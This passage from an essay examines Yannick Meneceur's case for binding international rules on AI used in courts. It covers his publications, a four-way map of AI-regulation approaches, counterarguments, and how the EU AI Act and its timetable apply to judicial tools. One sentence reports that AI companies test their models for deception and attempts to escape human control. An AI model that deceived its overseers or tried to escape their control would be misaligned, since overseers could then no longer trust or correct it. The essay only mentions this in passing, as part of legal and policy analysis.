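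The line between support and decision matters more as these tools spread. Of the 51 tools that the CEPEJ added to its list in 2025, 33 were for decision support and only two for predicting outcomes, according to its *2ème rapport sur l'utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle (IA) dans le système judiciaire* (2026). The decision-support category includes tools that summarise documents as well as ones that calculate sentences or compensation, so the 33 may not all recommend judgments. No country had reported a fully automated decision process without human supervision. But there is no systematic data on the tools' effects, so nobody knows how often judges simply accept their suggestions.

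## His case for binding international rules on AI

Meneceur wants binding international law to govern AI, including the tools that courts use. He made this argument in his book *L'intelligence artificielle en procès* ("Artificial intelligence on trial"), which the Belgian legal press Bruylant published in May 2020. In the subtitle, he calls it a *plaidoyer*, an advocate's speech in court, for international and European regulation.

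The book won the Cercle Montesquieu prize on 8 September 2021. The Cercle, a French association of company legal directors, has rewarded works on business law or on running a legal department since 1997. The Council of Europe's *Yannick Meneceur receives the Cercle Montesquieu 2021 Award* (2021) praised his commitment to a legal framework based on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council was his employer and also called the prize an endorsement of its own work, so its praise is not independent. The prize is better evidence that the book reached beyond human rights specialists to company lawyers, who would have to apply the rules he wanted.

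### From an ethics charter to binding law

Meneceur argued for an ethical approach to AI before he asked for binding law. In 2018 he wrote a book chapter on the need for a European ethics charter for AI, and his article on European courts that year said an ethical framework was urgently needed. By 2020 he was asking for regulation. His Université de Strasbourg CV lists articles from 2021 with the same emphasis, one on trust in judicial AI and another on the legal frameworks of intergovernmental organisations.

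His emphasis changed as he moved from the CEPEJ, which had just adopted a non-binding charter, to the department that supported the CAHAI. His job probably influenced him, but he was not simply repeating an agreed policy, since the book came out five months before the CAHAI's policy group settled on a binding convention.

His account of the technology changed less. In 2018 Meneceur wrote that the excitement about AI came from better machine learning, which uses statistics to represent a given environment, and not from a revolution in basic research. On this view, AI is a product that people design and sell, and the law can regulate it like other products. His description of machine learning still broadly fits how today's language models learn, but it is a poor guide to what they can do, which has grown enormously since then.

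### Why a charter may not be enough

AI ethics charters depend on the goodwill of their signatories. The University of Montpellier's *Between ethics and the law, who can regulate artificial intelligence systems?* observes that these charters have not led to a single sanction, or even mild censure. It attributes this to competition, because companies need new digital products to keep making profits and states want new means of governing and social control.

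Suppose a French court buys a program that summarises case files, and the program regularly leaves out evidence that helps the defendant. Under a charter, the court could complain to the company or stop using the program. Under a binding law, an authority could demand the technical records, order the company to fix the fault and fine it if it refused. The defendant might also have a right to an explanation. If the company is based abroad, French law alone may give the authority little practical power over it, which is one reason to want common rules.

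Meneceur applied this to the courts in an article for the law review *Dalloz IP/IT* in May 2021. Its title states his thesis, that trust in judicial AI will come from international regulation. This makes sense for courts in particular because a defendant, unlike a shopper, cannot choose the software and has no practical way to test it, so has to rely on someone else having checked it.

Regulation alone does not create trust, because people also need to see that someone enforces the rules and that the tools work. A court could follow every rule and still use a program that its judges find useless, as Meneceur knew from his own software project.

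### The Council of Europe's perspective

Meneceur sets out the institutional side of his argument in a chapter that his CV dates to 2022. It appeared in Bruylant's *Un droit de l'intelligence artificielle* (2023), a collection about whether AI needs general rules or separate ones for each sector. The English edition, *Artificial Intelligence Law* (2023), places the chapter under the administration of justice, although it covers AI policy as a whole.

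Meneceur began with the Council of Europe's record of regulating other technologies, digital and non-digital. He then described its work on algorithms and big data before 2019 and its work on AI since. The AI work is partly general, including the CAHAI and its successor committee, and partly made up of specialised texts for particular fields. So he did not treat a general treaty and sector rules as alternatives.

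The last part of the chapter discusses cooperation between international organisations, including the need for a common definition of AI. The definition determines which programs a law covers. For example, a company could calculate divorce payments with machine learning or with a formula that a programmer wrote. If the law covers only machine learning, it would not apply to the formula, even if the formula made the same mistakes.

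Meneceur also distinguished formal coordination between organisations from a "natural" kind that follows from their different mandates. The Council of Europe deals mainly with human rights and the European Union with its single market, so their texts can complement each other without a joint plan. Presno Linera and Meuwese note in *Regulating AI from Europe* (2025) that the two organisations completed the Framework Convention and the AI Act at almost the same time, in the summer of 2024.

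### "Four shades of AI regulation"

Meneceur also contributed to "Four shades of AI regulation", a 2022 attempt to map the whole debate, published in the French social science review *Réseaux*. He wrote it with Bilel Benbouzid of Gustave Eiffel University and Nathalie Smuha, a legal scholar at KU Leuven who had coordinated the expert group behind the European Commission's ethics guidelines for AI and advised the CAHAI. Meneceur's CV lists him as a contributing author, so the article is weaker evidence of his own opinions than the book.

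The article's subtitle on Cairn.info describes it as a map of "normative and definitional conflicts". People who disagree about how to control AI often have different things in mind when they use the word. The article separates four approaches:

| Approach | Who holds it | What they want to control |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | Thinkers worried about machines far more capable than people | Whether the machines' goals match human values |
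| Technical certification | Researchers who take responsibility for the systems they build | Measurable properties of the systems |
| Fundamental rights | Critics of AI's harmful effects | Harm to people's rights and shifts in power |
| Market regulation | European Union | The safety of AI products and services |

The alignment problem is the problem of making a machine's goals match human values. The article treats alignment and superintelligence as speculative concerns connected with transhumanism, the movement to extend human abilities through technology. This view was common among European lawyers and social scientists in 2022. It is much less convincing now, because leading AI companies test their own models for deception and attempts to escape human control, and many people who worry about alignment have no interest in transhumanism.

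The article grew out of a wider discussion at the review *Réseaux*. In 2021, Benbouzid and the sociologist Dominique Cardon wrote a call for papers for the review, *La gouvernance de l'Intelligence Artificielle*, which covered three subjects: new forms of regulation, engineers' efforts to make machines fair and explainable, and the alternatives that critics propose. These correspond roughly to the last three approaches in the table, and the call did not mention superintelligence.

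Meneceur's writing is closest to the fundamental rights approach. His objections to COMPAS and to predictive justice concern their effect on the person before the court, and he worked for a human rights organisation when he wrote them. But he also shares the European Union's preference for binding rules that apply before anything goes wrong.

### The arguments against him

Few people in this debate defend ethics charters as a complete answer. In *How to legally regulate artificial intelligence?* (2020), Alain Bensoussan, a technology lawyer at the Paris bar, called for a real legal framework for algorithms and a strategy that used ethics as well as law. In *Intelligence artificielle et ESS* (2025), Valérie Peugeot, a researcher on digital society, described self-regulation, fundamental rights and risk-based rules as approaches that add to one another.

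Supporters of self-regulation argue that companies understand their systems better than legislators do and can update a code of conduct in weeks, whereas a treaty takes years. The Framework Convention is evidence for their point about speed, since five years passed between the CAHAI's creation and the treaty's opening for signature, and ChatGPT was released during that time. But a company can also weaken its own code quickly, so the need for speed is a better reason to make law flexible than to do without it.

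Others think existing law already regulates much of AI. Winston Maxwell, who directs law and digital studies at Télécom Paris, told Caulier (2021) in *How can artificial intelligence be regulated?* that the EU's data protection regulation covers personal data and that sectors such as health and finance have their own rules. A medical regulator knows more about diagnosis than a general AI authority would.

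Meneceur and those who disagree with him here both accept that existing law applies to AI, but they differ over how much it fails to cover. Data protection law would apply to a program that mishandles a defendant's file. It would do little about a research tool that gives a judge a false account of the case law without using anyone's personal data. Courts also have no equivalent of a medicines agency to approve their tools, so the argument for relying on sector rules is weaker for courts than for health.

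The European Union adopted a general law on AI but kept separate rules for AI in regulated products and in banks, and more such rules could follow. Brunessen Bertrand examined the choice of a general law and its limits in the collection that includes Meneceur's chapter.

The objection about innovation has had more political influence. Its supporters say that compliance costs fall hardest on young European companies, while American and Chinese competitors grow under looser rules. De Roucy-Rochegonde (2024), in *L'Intelligence artificielle*, writes that France was reluctant about the AI Act because it wanted to protect Mistral AI, a French developer of language models. According to VU Amsterdam, sceptics were still warning in early 2026 that the Act would set the EU back.

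The cost to companies is real, and small firms have fewer lawyers to deal with it. But the objection is weaker for courts, because the state is the main buyer of court software and can insist on reliability in its contracts whatever the law requires. Delay is the greater danger for courts, because it would prolong the unauthorised use of commercial tools that Meneceur's 2025 study reported.

De Roucy-Rochegonde agrees with Meneceur that regulation needs to be international, and thinks it makes sense only if it is global. Smuha gave a more strategic reason in a 2023 article on the emerging international law of AI, arguing that countries need to take a position in the negotiations before others decide for them.

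Mei and Sag (2025) challenge the human rights argument itself in *The Illusion of Rights-Based AI Regulation*. They compared European and American rules on data privacy, cybersecurity, healthcare, labour and misinformation, and concluded that the EU uses the language of rights as cover for rules really meant to manage systemic risks and keep institutions stable. They do not claim that the American model is better. If they are right, Meneceur can still defend binding rules, but he cannot treat a promise in a European law's preamble as proof that the law protects people's rights.

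### The AI Act and the courts

The EU's AI Act is the best test of his argument because it is binding and covers most sectors. Ho-Dac (2024) describes how it turned the EU's earlier ethics guidelines into law, with duties modelled on product safety rules. The Act sorts AI systems by risk and bans a few uses. One ban covers using only a person's profile or personality to predict that they will commit a crime.

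The Act permits high-risk AI systems under strict conditions, and court tools can fall into this category. It includes systems that help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a particular case, as well as similar systems for out-of-court dispute resolution. It does not cover purely administrative tools, such as those that remove names from judgments or allocate work. If a law firm uses the same research program as a judge, the firm's use is not high-risk under this heading.

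There are exceptions for systems that perform a narrow procedural task, prepare for a human assessment or improve work that a person has already finished. This helps explain why the Cour de cassation's working group expected most of its possible uses to fall outside the category. A program that puts documents in date order would probably qualify, but one that selects the precedents a judge reads could influence the result. Smuha and Hendrickx (2023), in *AI and the Administration of Justice*, tested a draft of the Act on a tool for finding precedents and concluded that the draft left many questions open.

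The company that supplies a high-risk system must manage its risks, check its data, keep technical records and design it so that people can oversee it. A court that uses one must assign trained people to supervise it and assess its effect on fundamental rights. The Act's preamble says that AI may support judges but must not replace them, and the final decision must remain human. This is very close to Meneceur's position. However, a preamble only guides interpretation, and no article of the Act expressly bans an AI judge.

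Enforcement is also less strict than it sounds. The supplier of a court tool assesses whether its own system complies, without outside approval, and each country can decide how far its public authorities face fines. Barichella (2025) lists the reliance on self-assessment among the Act's weaknesses, along with its slow adaptation to new technology and its focus on individual harm over harm to society. He counts the risk-based method and the technology-neutral definition of AI as strengths.

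A further difficulty is that the Act sets general requirements and leaves standards bodies to work out what they mean in practice. Gornet (2025), in *From trustworthy AI to technical standards*, found that many choices about values end up in those standards. A standards committee that includes company engineers may now choose between fairness measures, a choice that Meneceur, writing about COMPAS, wanted to leave to the law and the courts.

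The Act came into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties apply in stages. The original timetable was:

| Date | Duties |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans, and training for staff who use AI |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including those for high-risk court tools |
| 2 August 2027 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products |

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, partly because the technical standards were late. The rules for court tools would then apply by 2 December 2027. The Commission also wanted to relax the training duty and drop public registration for systems that qualify for an exception. The European Parliament and the member governments had to agree to the proposal. Otherwise, the high-risk rules would still apply from August 2026. The bans and the rules for general-purpose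 models apply in late 2026 in either case.

The delay to the high-risk rules matters for Meneceur's argument that regulation will create trust, because the French justice ministry's secure assistant was due before they took effect. The Framework Convention could not quickly substitute for them, because it still needed ratifications and leaves each country to work out the details.

None of the main publications on Meneceur's CV is explicitly about the final version of the AI Act or the Framework Convention. His doctoral thesis is the most likely place to find a full assessment of either.
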